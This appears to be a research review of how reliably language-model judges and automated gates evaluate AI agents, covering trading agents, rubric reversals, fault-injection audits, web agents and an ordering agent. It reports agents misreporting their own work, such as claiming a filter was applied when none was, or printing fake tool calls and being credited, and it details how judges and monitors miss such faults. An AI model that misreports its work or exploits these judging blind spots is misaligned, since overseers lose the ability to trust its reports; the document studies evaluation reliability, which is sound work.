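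The size of the drop also suggests that the wrong rationales had much more than one isolated error. With six equally weighted criteria, cutting one from 5 to 1 lowers the mean by only 0.67. The wrong rationales scored 2.91 points below the ordinary ones, so the average mark must have fallen on at least five criteria. The rationales may have been wrong in nearly every respect, or the judges may have let one fault lower every mark. A single order in the wrong direction could lower the mean much less, and averaging could again hide the error.

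Chang and colleagues attribute the penalty for short rationales to a threshold at about 60 tokens, but the scores from their ordinary rounds do not support this. As an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote rationales of fewer than 60 tokens in 211 of its 250 rounds, yet its average score was within 0.02 points of the averages for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-235B, which almost never wrote so little. Given the overall mean of 4.35, Gemini's average must have been above 4.1. It could not have exceeded 2.1 if the judges had given those 211 rationales about 1.54 each.

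The judges therefore scored many short rationales well, and something other than brevity must explain most of the marks the controls lost. The lack of hedging may have lowered the mark for handling uncertainty, but that criterion can explain at most 0.67 of the 2.81 points. The paper acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish a preference for a certain style from a preference for rationales that address every rubric item. The penalty is large and consistent for these 50 texts, but it isn't evidence of a general bias against short answers.

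LiveMACE has a clearer example of a judge marking down sound conduct because the agent didn't report it. In one round, DeepSeek-V3.2 followed every rule but never mentioned any of them, and the judge gave it 0.1 out of 1 for auditability. The low score was fair because the agent's instructions required it to state which rules it had checked. But a separate program had already given the round full marks for following the rules, so anyone who used the auditability score to measure safe trading would have wrongly concluded that the agent traded unsafely.

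### High agreement on the total and low agreement on limits

Before accepting any ranking, Chang and colleagues measured how well their judges agreed by averaging kappa across all pairs of judges. They weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. They decided in advance that a value of at least 0.4 would justify a headline claim.

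| Score | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Total | 0.72 |
| Action coherence | 0.94 |
| Risk alignment | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty handling | 0.79 |
| Position sizing | 0.76 |
| Information use | 0.60 |
| Constraint awareness | 0.20 |

The total passes easily, so reporting only that figure would hide that the judges nearly failed to agree on constraint awareness. This criterion covers limits on cash, exposure and borrowing, where a mistake could matter far more than an awkward explanation.

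The wording was at least part of the problem. In a follow-up test, Chang and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of the marks for this criterion so that a 5 required calculating the figures and comparing them with the limits. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 of the rationales, the average mark fell by 0.42, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost first place on this criterion to Qwen3-235B. Some of Claude's lead under the old wording had apparently come from discussing the limits at length without doing the calculations. Only one judge took part, so the test does not show whether the new wording would make the three judges agree more.

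One hard rule for the LiveMACE agents limited any single asset to 15% of the portfolio. GPT-5.4 broke it 31 times per 100 decisions, and Qwen3-Max 36 times. According to Zhao and colleagues, the agents generally miscalculated how much of the asset they would hold after the trade, rather than ignoring the rule. They combined existing holdings, new orders and price changes incorrectly. An agent that makes this mistake can mention the limit in its rationale and conclude that the trade respects it, so a judge has to repeat the calculation to discover the breach. Zhao and colleagues used a program to do the calculation and passed its results to the judge.

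Judging by its name, "action coherence" is the criterion most likely to cover a trade that contradicts the analysis. The three judges agreed almost perfectly on it, but they would also agree if they all missed the same contradictions.

When Chang and colleagues used each judge alone, all three put Claude first but ranked the other agents differently. Claude also stayed first when they removed it from the panel of judges, so a preference for its own writing does not explain its lead. The other three agents' averages were within 0.03 points of each other, so it is natural that judges ranked them differently. *TraderBench* also reports variation between judges, which is a good reason to use more than one but does not show which judge is right.

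Chang and colleagues work at Blossom AI and propose their procedure as a tool for firms that buy or deploy financial agents, so they have an interest in showing that unchecked judges are unreliable. They fixed their main predictions and thresholds before collecting the data, and they report results that limit their own ranking, but an independent replication would be valuable.

### One, two or no faults in the same record

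Xue's audit study measures detection more directly because every faulty record has a clean version. Its auditors were language models that listed broken rules instead of assigning a score. They received either a trading record or a log of tool calls from a simulated operations agent, along with four rules the record was supposed to follow.

Each case has three versions. In one trading case, a rule limits each holding to 0.35 of the portfolio unless the record explains the exception. The clean version shows the weight that the risk check allowed and notes any reduction. In the one-fault version, the agent's intended weight is 0.56 and the system approves it without any note, which breaks the limit. The two-fault version changes only the agent's intended weight, to 0.28. The system still approves 0.56, so it also breaks a rule requiring it to record any change to the agent's decision.

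The second fault resembles a contradicted trade, since the approved holding is twice the agent's target. But that target is just a number in a field, with no argument for the auditor to follow. The study also counts reported faults instead of measuring a change in a rubric score.

Xue made 100 such sets, 60 from trading records and 40 from tool logs, and had DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5 audit all 300 records. Xue told both models that a record might contain no defects, one or several. In the table, the "main fault" is the broken limit, or its equivalent in the tool logs.

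| Result, out of 100 records | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version: reports at least one fault | 98 | 45 |
| One fault: reports it | 92 | 78 |
| Two faults: reports the main fault | 81 | 37 |
| Two faults: reports both | 78 | 23 |
| Two faults: reports both and nothing else | 21 | 7 |

Both auditors reported the main fault less often when the record contained a second one. Xue analysed each auditor separately on three sources of records. Recall fell in five of the six comparisons, with a median drop of 27 percentage points, and three of the drops remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GLM-5 had the largest drop, from 100% to 48% on the tool logs.

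If a gate rejects every record with a reported fault, adding a second fault would rarely have helped a bad record pass. GLM-5 reported at least one of the two faults in 99 of 100 two-fault records, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 97. Missing one of the faults becomes serious if the gate blocks only certain faults. In 62 of the records, GLM-5 reported the unexplained change but not the main fault, so a gate that blocked only the main fault would have let all 62 through.

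DeepSeek V4 Pro reported at least one fault in 98% of clean records. If any reported fault counts as a flag, its paired discrimination can be at most 0.02, and the same calculation gives GLM-5 a limit of 0.55. DeepSeek V4 Pro may still have recognised many planted faults, because its reports on clean records may have concerned other rules. But only about 15% of all the faults it reported were correct. Together with its recall, this implies that it listed about six faults per record, and a person would have to check them all to find the real ones.

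The experiment covers two models and one combination of faults, with a single attempt at each record, so it can't support an estimate for auditors in general. These auditors had clear rules and the relevant evidence, so a lack of either can't explain the defects they missed.

### An error in the answer key

Xue introduced the matched design after finding a mistake in an earlier version of the test. The procedure that made one-fault records harder had broken a second rule by adding an unexplained change, but the answer key listed only the first violation. An auditor that correctly reported the change was therefore penalized for a false alarm. Xue had initially thought recall was lower on these records because auditors preferred another reading of the same step, but withdrew this interpretation after discovering that the other reading described a real fault.

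Correcting the key removed the unfair penalties but did not restore recall of the original fault, because reporting a different fault did not count as finding the original one. On the old trading records, recall still fell from 93% to 30% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 78% to 32% for GLM-5.

The old instructions were also flawed. They told auditors of trading records that exactly one record had been tampered with, and auditors of tool logs that exactly one step contained a single defect. An auditor that stopped after finding one fault may have been following these instructions. Under the new instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro's recall on two-fault trading records was 70% to 73%, but the records had changed too, so the better instructions may not fully explain the result.

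For the new test, Xue wrote two separate programs to check the rules and kept a record only if the full list of broken rules matched the answer key. This is a sensible precaution for anyone who plants faults, because one fault can break several rules. For example, a trade that contradicts its analysis may also exceed a position limit or make the final message to the client false. If the key listed only the contradiction, a careful judge would lose points for reporting the other faults.

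Xue also used the old records to test different instructions. Naming the rule to check raised recall on two-fault records from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5. A general instruction to work step by step raised GLM-5's recall to 62% but hardly changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's. This suggests the auditors could often recognise the fault when directed to it. But Xue does not report precision for this test, so some of the gain may have come from the auditors flagging more faults overall, whether real or not.

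### Why some financial results look better

*MBABench* reports a much more favourable result, an accuracy of 0.92 for its judge on 408 expert annotations (about 33 disagreements). As with other agreement figures, how many faults the judge could have missed depends on how common they were. If 10% of the annotations recorded a fault, a judge with no false alarms could reach 0.92 by finding only a fifth of the faults. If half did, it would have to find at least 84%.

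The experiments also give judges different tasks. Answering one defined question about a piece of work is easier than searching a long record for an unknown number of faults, as Xue's auditors had to do. The large gain from naming the rule supports this explanation, as do the earlier experiments in which judges did better when they scored one step at a time. Precise wording should also help, since the marks for constraint awareness changed so much when Chang and colleagues rewrote that criterion.

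Some of the difference comes from what counts as the right answer. Chang and colleagues argue that human experts cannot supply the right answer for investment rationales, because they too must wait for the returns and may be swayed by a polished memo. This is a good argument about whether an investment was wise, and it means that a judge's high agreement with experts could partly reflect shared taste. It does not apply to a trade that contradicts the agent's own analysis or exceeds a written limit. Those faults are visible in the record as soon as the agent places the order, so an evaluator could plant them in TradeArena or LiveMACE runs and test a judge without waiting for the returns.

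## Experiments that change the rubric and leave the work unchanged

Unlike fault injection, which changes the work, this experiment changes the rubric to test whether the judge applies the criteria at all. Suppose one criterion requires a trading agent's order to match its analysis, and a reversed version requires the order to contradict it. If the agent concludes in its analysis that it should sell, and then either buys or sells, the run satisfies exactly one of the two versions. A judge that applies the criterion will therefore change its verdict after the reversal, instead of repeating a verdict based on its general impression of the run.

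Agreement with human graders can't distinguish between these two judges. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* points out that a judge can agree with a person even where the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

### Reversing a criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The judge assessed a chatbot's reply to each conversation, not an agent run. Two open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the replies. Mistral 7B wrote the reversed criteria, and Qwen2.5 7B judged every reply under both the original and reversed criteria. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand but do not report how many were sound.

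The first three rows below are their results. The last two follow from the same counts.

| Pairs of verdicts | Gemma's replies (1,000) | Llama's replies (999) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed, as expected | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 | 31 |
| "Violated" both times | 824 | 646 |
| Reversals if the two verdicts were unrelated | 170 | 327 |
| Most reversals possible with this many "satisfied" verdicts | 184 | 384 |

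If every reversed criterion were the exact opposite of its original, half of the verdicts should have been "satisfied", but only 184 of the 2,000 verdicts on Gemma's replies were. The reversal rates are therefore low mainly because the judge rarely returned "satisfied", and two unrelated verdicts would have differed about as often. Some of the reversals must also be noise, but the study did not repeat judgments under an unchanged criterion to measure it.

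The same judge did poorly when the researchers changed the reply instead. For 493 criteria, Mistral 7B wrote one reply meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge passed only the first in 37.7% of pairs, only the second in 17.8%, and both in 21.7%. The difference between the first two rates gives a paired discrimination of 0.20.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained small text classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. The classifiers' balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, well above chance. The researchers suspect that a criterion's wording influences the judge independently of the reply. But a classifier can also learn that some criteria are harder to satisfy. For example, any competent judge will fail most replies on a criterion that demands a specific drug and its exact starting dose.

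### Other explanations for the unchanged verdicts

Some of the reversed criteria may not have been true opposites. If the original is "recommends seeing a doctor" and the reversal is "advises against seeing a doctor", a reply that never mentions doctors violates both, and the judge is right to return the same verdict twice. This explanation fits the data well, because nearly all the unchanged verdicts were "violated". A person checking the pair could easily mistake it for a true reversal. Without independent labels for the reversed criteria, it is impossible to tell how many of the 824 unchanged verdicts were mistakes.

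Confusion over negation could also play a part, though the judge is not simply skipping the word "not". If it were, it would read both versions as the same criterion, and a reply that satisfied one would also satisfy the other. For Gemma's replies, the judge returned "satisfied" 133 times under one version and 51 times under the other, but only eight replies received it under both. It is more plausible that the judge answers negated criteria the wrong way round. Given the criterion "does not mention the dose", for example, it might see that the dose is missing and answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes". It would then return "violated" under both versions. The word "not" was also more common in the criteria that the judge marked as violated, but this is weak support because those criteria may have been harder to meet.

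Bagaria's judge, Qwen2.5 7B, was also weak. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on single yes/no criteria for research reports and coding agents' trajectories, and compared 2,458 verdicts per model with human labels. On the research reports, Llama 3.1 8B, which is close in size and age to Qwen2.5 7B, had a balanced accuracy of 51.6%, barely above chance. Qwen3.5 9B scored 88.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5%. On the coding trajectories, which were about seven times as long, the best score was GPT-5.4's 89.4%. Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous criteria, so these figures are probably higher than a team would get with an unedited rubric. Still, they make it unlikely that a current judge would respond to reversed criteria as badly as Qwen2.5 7B did.

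### Renumbering the scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on a scale from 1 to 5, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor", and left the criteria unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should still assign the same level of quality, using the new number for it. The researchers converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s and checked whether it matched the original.

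Judges do not always repeat their scores even when the scale is unchanged, so each judge also scored everything a second time with the normal numbering. The reversal deficit is the share of scores that matched between the two normal passes minus the share that matched after the reversal. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores under the normal numbering and 80.8% after the reversal, a deficit of 0.169. GPT-5.4 had a similar share matching after the reversal, 81.9%, but its deficit was 0.042 because it had repeated 86.2% under the normal numbering.

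These are the deficits for five of the seven judges. MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

| Judge | SummEval (summaries) | BiGGen-Bench (varied tasks) | MT-Bench (chat) | JudgeBench (correctness) | RewardBench (helpfulness and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
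| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 30 it was above 0.02, the level that Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter, and in 25 of those 30 the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Larger models were not necessarily steadier, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a bigger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

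This is better evidence than the criterion reversals because it covers recent judges and controls for noise, but it concerns a different failure. A judge could assess the work correctly, including its defects, and still give it the wrong score because it tends to give good work high numbers. Most real rubrics use high numbers for good work, so this tendency would usually do no harm. The deficit also counts every changed score equally, whether the score moved by one point or four.

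The effect was smaller for some criteria that a judge can check against a source. On the news summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring a summary's factual consistency with its article, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that checkable criteria are less affected, since safety was among the most affected criteria on another benchmark even though its descriptions were fairly explicit. If they are right, "the order matches the analysis" should be one of the less affected criteria.

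They also tried averaging a normal score with a converted reversed score. Compared with a single normal pass, this brought the judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons and raised accuracy in 17 of 21 other comparisons. But averaging any two passes reduces noise, which could explain these gains. When the researchers tested four open-weight judges with equal numbers of passes, the mixed average never clearly beat both alternatives (two normal passes and two reversed passes) in any of the 20 settings. Averaging also cannot recover a defect that the judge misses in both passes.

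### When a specific criterion changes the verdict

Changing the criteria can greatly change a capable judge's verdicts. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 security reports on 12 synthetic cloud systems. Of these reports, 24 were correct and 48 each contained one planted flaw, such as a missing or invented finding. Three Claude 5.5 models judged the reports and could see each system's full inventory. Under most of the rubrics, a report passed only if it met every check.

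Without any checks, all three judges passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed 100% of the reports with a missing finding, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%. With the first two of six handwritten checks per system, Sonnet caught 52.1% of the flaws in the set, and with four it caught 74.0%. With all six, it caught every flaw and still passed 95.8% of the correct reports. The reports, the judge and the evidence were the same each time, so the difference must come from the rubric.

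Whoever wrote the checks by hand knew which problems each system contained. Asgari and colleagues also tested reports that omitted a real weakness the checks' writer had not anticipated, and the same checks caught none of these omissions. A revised rubric caught all of them with one open question, which asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. The researchers then let models review the revised rubric for ambiguity and gaps. When the models were free to rewrite it, they deleted or narrowed the open question in many of the resulting rubrics, and the share of unanticipated omissions caught fell to between 8.3% and 66.7%.

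Specific criteria can also require the wrong things. Twelve checks written by Opus caught every flaw but passed only 4.2% of the correct reports, because they required content, such as recommended fixes, that was not part of the task. Asgari and colleagues interpret Bagaria's classifier result as a sign that a rubric's content largely determines its verdicts. Their own evidence comes from one family of judges, and the security reports are synthetic, but they found a similar, though often smaller, effect on two public datasets with human labels.

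*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with and without expert criteria on actual agent work. The agents built financial models in spreadsheets, a task that took human experts 18.3 hours on average. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could open the spreadsheets and look up company filings. Its scores correlated with human grades at 0.204 when it used a short general prompt and at 0.627 when it used detailed rubrics by finance professionals.

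Several things changed at once in this comparison. Someone without financial expertise wrote the general prompt, which asked for one overall score from 0 to 100, while the judge received the expert rubric one category at a time. The human graders also used the expert rubric, so a judge with the same rubric would tend to agree with them more. Only ten of the 25 tasks had human grades. If the correlation covers the 20 spreadsheets that agents built for those ten tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 0.627 runs from about 0.26 to 0.84.

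The judge was too generous even with the rubric. Human graders gave GPT-5.4's models an average of 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6's 61.8% on the ten tasks, while the judge's averages over all 25 tasks were 87.5% and 83.0%. Those averages cover different tasks, but Krumdick and colleagues also report that the judge overrated the agents' work relative to the human grades. Correlation does not detect this kind of error, because adding 20 points to every score leaves it unchanged, but the error would let more bad work through a gate with a fixed threshold.

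Expert criteria probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In REFLECT, named criteria did not always help the judges of research runs.

### Does general impression override the criteria?

A judge may form an overall opinion of the work and let that opinion decide its answers on individual criteria. This would explain why fluent but broken work sometimes gets good scores. In an example that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, a coding agent was told to protect secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asked for a key, and the agent refused, citing the rule. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided revealing its instructions. The judge answered "yes" because the agent had refused to reveal the key, even though the agent had revealed an instruction by citing the rule.

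*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) also provides some systematic evidence of such a pull towards the generally preferred response. It gave Qwen3 judges opposing criteria for choosing between the same two responses. The judges could follow criteria in either direction, but they were consistently less accurate when the criterion favoured the response that most people liked less.

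A halo effect should also make a judge's marks on different criteria correlate more strongly than the quality of the work justifies. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this in essay scoring. After a statistical adjustment meant to remove real differences in quality, the correlation averaged 0.26 for model judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across them. Human raters' correlations ranged from 0 to 0.26 under one version of the adjustment and, for the same raters, from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. The study therefore supports a modest halo effect in model judges but not the claim that they are more prone to it than people.

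The criterion reversals support this explanation less than their headline figures suggest. A judge swayed by fluent text should return "satisfied" under both versions of a criterion, but Qwen2.5 7B did so for only 0.8% of Gemma's replies and 3.1% of Llama's. It might have rejected replies under both versions because it had formed a poor impression of them, but that would not explain undeserved good scores.

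The security reports suggest a narrower explanation, that a capable judge's general impression probably matters most when the rubric is vague or does not mention the defect. Judges asked only for an overall verdict usually accepted a well-made report with a finding missing. But Sonnet rejected every one of those reports when a check named the missing finding, so its favourable impression did not prevent it from applying the check.

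A direct test would change both the rubric and the work. An experimenter could show a judge the reversed trade and its clean parent and ask, in separate calls, whether each order matches the analysis and whether it contradicts it. A judge that applies the criteria would give opposite answers to the two questions, and each answer would change between the faulty run and its parent. Repeating each call would measure the noise, and adding polished and clumsy versions of both runs would show how much the writing quality affects the answers. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a related design for judges of images and text. It includes examples on which human verdicts conflict between criteria, so a single overall preference can't be right on all of them.

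## Comparisons with human review of real agent runs

Experimenters who plant faults or rewrite criteria know the right answer, but they also choose which faults the judge sees. The alternative is to collect runs that agents produced on their own, have people review them, and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. These runs have no clean parents, so the comparison has to use recall minus the false-alarm rate instead of paired discrimination. Human reviewers also overlook defects, and a judge that catches one they missed will appear to have raised a false alarm.

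### Web agents that misreported their own success

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by agents that operate a web browser. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL) attempted tasks from five existing benchmarks. The tasks included shopping online, posting on a forum and updating a schedule in business software. Six experts in web agents read the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning. For each run, they recorded whether the agent had achieved the goal, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had repeated itself without making progress. On a subset of the runs, a second expert agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

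Twelve judges then answered the same question about success. Most read the agent's reasoning and actions, plus either a screenshot or a text outline of the final page. They did not see the pages the agent had visited earlier.

Lù and colleagues mainly report precision, the share of runs the judge passed that the experts also considered successful. The best judge, GPT-4o with the text outline, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. These judges date from early 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

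Precision depends on how often the agents succeed as well as on the judge, so it doesn't show what share of the failures a judge caught. The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts for GPT-4o on three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs | Successful, according to experts | Passed by the judge | Precision | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
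| WebArena (general websites) | 310 | 119 | 151 | 70% | 45 of 191 (24%) | 13 of 119 (11%) |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 276 | 79 | 108 | 63% | 40 of 197 (20%) | 11 of 79 (14%) |
| WorkArena++ (business software) | 348 | 52 | 46 | 63% | 17 of 296 (6%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |

The judge had the same precision on the last two benchmarks, although it passed 20% of the failed runs on one and only 6% on the other, WorkArena++. Agents succeeded so rarely on WorkArena++ that those failed runs still made up more than a third of the runs the judge passed.

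Over the three benchmarks, GPT-4o caught 85% of the failures and rejected 19% of the successes, a difference of 0.66. That is much better than the precision figure might suggest, but a third of the runs it passed were still failures, and a developer who trained a new agent on those runs would be training it on the failures too. The judge agreed with the experts on 84% of the runs, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 73%.

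The judge's errors varied by agent. On WebArena, it gave Qwen2.5-VL a success rate of 52.6% and GPT-4o 50.0%, while the experts found rates of 33.3% and 42.3%. The judge therefore ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

In several of the errors that Lù and colleagues describe, the judge accepted the agent's own account. One user asked an agent to filter a list in business software by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although it had applied no filter. The judge repeated this claim in its rationale and passed the run. More generally, altering only an agent's stated reasoning can make judges approve failed runs more often.

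The judge sometimes reported successes that had not happened. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, the agent added the right cereal to the cart, told the user that it had found the product, and stopped without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

Another test suggests that a judge depends heavily on the agent's record of its own work. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when it was given a screenshot of the final page and 60.7% when it was given no view of the page. Nearly all of its ability to recognise success must therefore have come from the agent's actions and reasoning. The test did not separate those two, so it is unclear how much came from the reasoning, which made misreported values harder to detect in Ghafouri's hospital study.

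The same judge could hardly detect side effects. The published percentages imply that 72 of the 1,106 runs in the test set had them. Without a view of the final page, GPT-4o mini flagged 76% of those runs, but it also flagged about 69% of the others. With a screenshot, the figures were 32% and about 31%. An agent that buys the right product along with several unwanted ones may still achieve its goal, so a judge asked only about success could miss the defect. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the experts may come from the labels, since deciding which actions "could" have side effects takes judgment. Lù and colleagues report how well the experts agreed on success but not on side effects.

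The benchmarks' own coded checks tended to make the opposite error, rejecting successful runs. Their precision was 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. In one task, the agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check rejected an answer naming Acadia National Park because it was a full sentence rather than just the park's name.

### Credit for work the agent never did

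A false approval is easier to verify when the agent did almost nothing than when it missed a search filter. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, 9,218 runs in total. A model judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, supplied all or part of the score for 4,096 of them. It read the task, a summary of the run, the files the agent produced and a rubric.

A program then found 182 positive scores with little sign of work behind them, such as scores for runs with empty output or without a required file. Claude Opus 4.6 read the full record for each one and concluded that 143 of the scores had no support. The researchers changed those scores to zero.

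| What happened in the run | Unsupported scores |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of room for more text | 86 |
| The judge mistook the answer in its rubric for the agent's answer | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but ran nothing | 20 |
| The agent's output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one of the 26 rubric cases, the agent had to find anomalies in a table of places and replied that there were none. The rubric's reference answer named two, and the judge credited the agent with finding both. A reference answer usually makes a judge more accurate, but here it supplied the anomalies that were missing from the agent's work.

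In another run, the agent had to write its answer to a file. It put the correct answer inside text that resembled a command to write the file, but it never ran the command, so no file was created. The judge gave it full marks. Someone grading only the answer could defend that score, but the task also required the file.

The 143 unsupported scores are 3.5% of those in which the judge took part. Twelve open-weight models that ran on a single graphics card with a limited context window received 124 of the 143. Based on the number of judged tasks that each model attempted, about 10% of these models' judged scores were unsupported, compared with 0.7% for the 30 commercial models. Without the audit, the judge's scores would have understated the gap between the weaker and stronger agents.

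These figures don't measure the judge's overall rate of false approvals, because the program could pick out only runs that showed certain signs of failure. A run in which the agent did a lot of work and then misreported the result might never have reached the auditor. The auditor was another language model, one of the 42 that the benchmark ranked.

Liu and colleagues asked human experts to score 100 of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average, and the audit reduced this to 0.049. The only change the audit could make was to set a score to zero, so inflated scores must have caused at least half of the original gap. But the improvement adds up to only 4.9 points over the 100 runs, and as few as five wrongly credited runs could account for it.

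### Evidence lost between the screen and the judge

An agent can also give a good answer without checking it. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 questions about live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each question, people wrote a short list of facts that the agent had to see on the screen before it could answer reliably.

In one task, a user with five years' experience in finance and no technical background wanted a beginner's certificate in data analysis from the online course site Coursera. The agent waited on the home page without searching or opening a course, then recommended a Google certificate and described it as suitable for beginners. The home page showed only the course's name and provider, so the agent had not checked whether the course suited beginners, which mattered most to this user. An outcome-only judge would probably still pass the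 answer, because the advice is plausible.

The judge in this study works in three stages. It first turns every screenshot into text, including descriptions of pictures and icons. It then matches the agent's claims and the required facts to passages in that text, and finally assigns one of four labels:

- the agent failed the task
- the answer completes the task, but the agent never saw the required evidence
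- the agent saw the evidence, but its answer includes claims that go beyond it
- the evidence fully supports the answer

According to this judge, the strongest agent, based on Gemini, completed 83.2% of the tasks, but the evidence fully supported its answer in only 48.6%. In 12.7% it had not seen the required evidence, and in 21.8% it had added unsupported claims.

To validate the judge, human annotators labelled 126 runs. The main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave the same label in 115 of them (91.3%), and the average over three judge models was 90.5%. The average kappa was 0.85, so the agreement isn't just due to one label being very common. The judges and the annotators almost always agreed on whether the agent had completed the task. They disagreed more about whether the agent had seen the evidence and whether the evidence supported its claims. On tasks that depended on pictures or layout, agreement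 fell to between 83% and 86%.

The same judge agreed with the annotators in 89% to 97% of cases when it received text extracted from the screenshots. When it received the screenshots themselves, agreement was only 58% to 72%, depending on the length of the run and how the researchers fed it the images. Reading dozens of images at once apparently causes more errors than converting each one to text.

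The conversion can also lose the decisive detail. In one run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture and mentioned its round top and slim legs, both visible in the product photo but missing from the extracted text. All three judges therefore failed to recognise that the answer was fully supported, and the later stages could not have corrected the mistake.

Another disagreement shows the same loss with a different result. An agent looking for a family-friendly recreation area viewed photos of one and claimed they showed a child playing in the sand. The annotators decided the agent had seen the relevant page but the photos did not support the claim. Two judges had extracted only the page's text, so they concluded that the agent had never seen the required evidence. The main judge accepted the claim and marked the answer as fully supported.

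Missing evidence can therefore make a judge either too strict or too lenient. This study's instructions tell the judge to treat anything absent from the extracted text as unsupported, so a lost detail usually leads it to reject good work. Lù and colleagues' judges had no such rule and tended to accept the agent's account when the page did not settle the matter. A developer who knows that some evidence will be missing has to decide which error would do less harm.

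Nam and colleagues also had three people review all 27 of the Gemini agent's runs that the main judge had put in the "never saw the evidence" group. All three agreed with the judge on 25, so the label is reliable when the judge assigns it. The researchers point out that this doesn't show how many such runs the judge put in other groups.

### The ordering agent and its gate

The study of the food and drink ordering agent compares a judge and gate from a working product with a person's review of the full record. Lumivate, the researchers' employer, evaluated the agent for a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions, and places an order only after the customer confirms it.

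The agent was in use, but the conversations came from a test program rather than customers. For each conversation, called a round in the study, the program chose a type of situation, a language, and whether the customer had an account. Each round had five to nine customer turns. An analyst read the transcripts and tool calls and recorded a pattern when the same problem occurred in several rounds.

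Zhang and colleagues report that the automatic system caught two of the nine patterns (22%) that the analyst found in one batch. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 55%, because there were so few patterns. In a batch of 100 rounds, the review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate flagged none of the rounds.

These two results probably measure different things. The smaller batch covers rounds 166 to 196 and the larger one covers rounds 166 to 265, so the first seems to be part of the second. A gate that flagged 0% of the 100 rounds could not have caught two patterns in the first 31. The two catches more likely came from the system's separate log of every case where the judge gives a zero on one of its three criteria, so the 22% would describe the judge's scores rather than the gate.

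The second figure was also almost certain before anyone read a conversation, because the gate ignores the judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval of 0% to 14% for the gate's recall, but such an interval accounts for chance in which defects came up, and chance had little effect on this result.

An older set of 381 rounds supports this explanation. The gate failed 121 of them, all because the agent had not responded. In another 144 rounds, the agent responded and the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug, but the gate passed them all. With the 125 notes from the later set of 220 rounds, that makes 269 warnings that had no effect.

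Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the failure comes from recording and wiring, not perception. The rubric had no category for keeping track of the cart, obeying safeguards, recovering from mistakes or protecting the customer's safety, and 15 of the 30 patterns they found across the project fall into those groups. The study did not test how many of the 23 defects the judge had mentioned in its notes, so it would be misleading to say that the judge caught none of them.

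### Defects that span several turns

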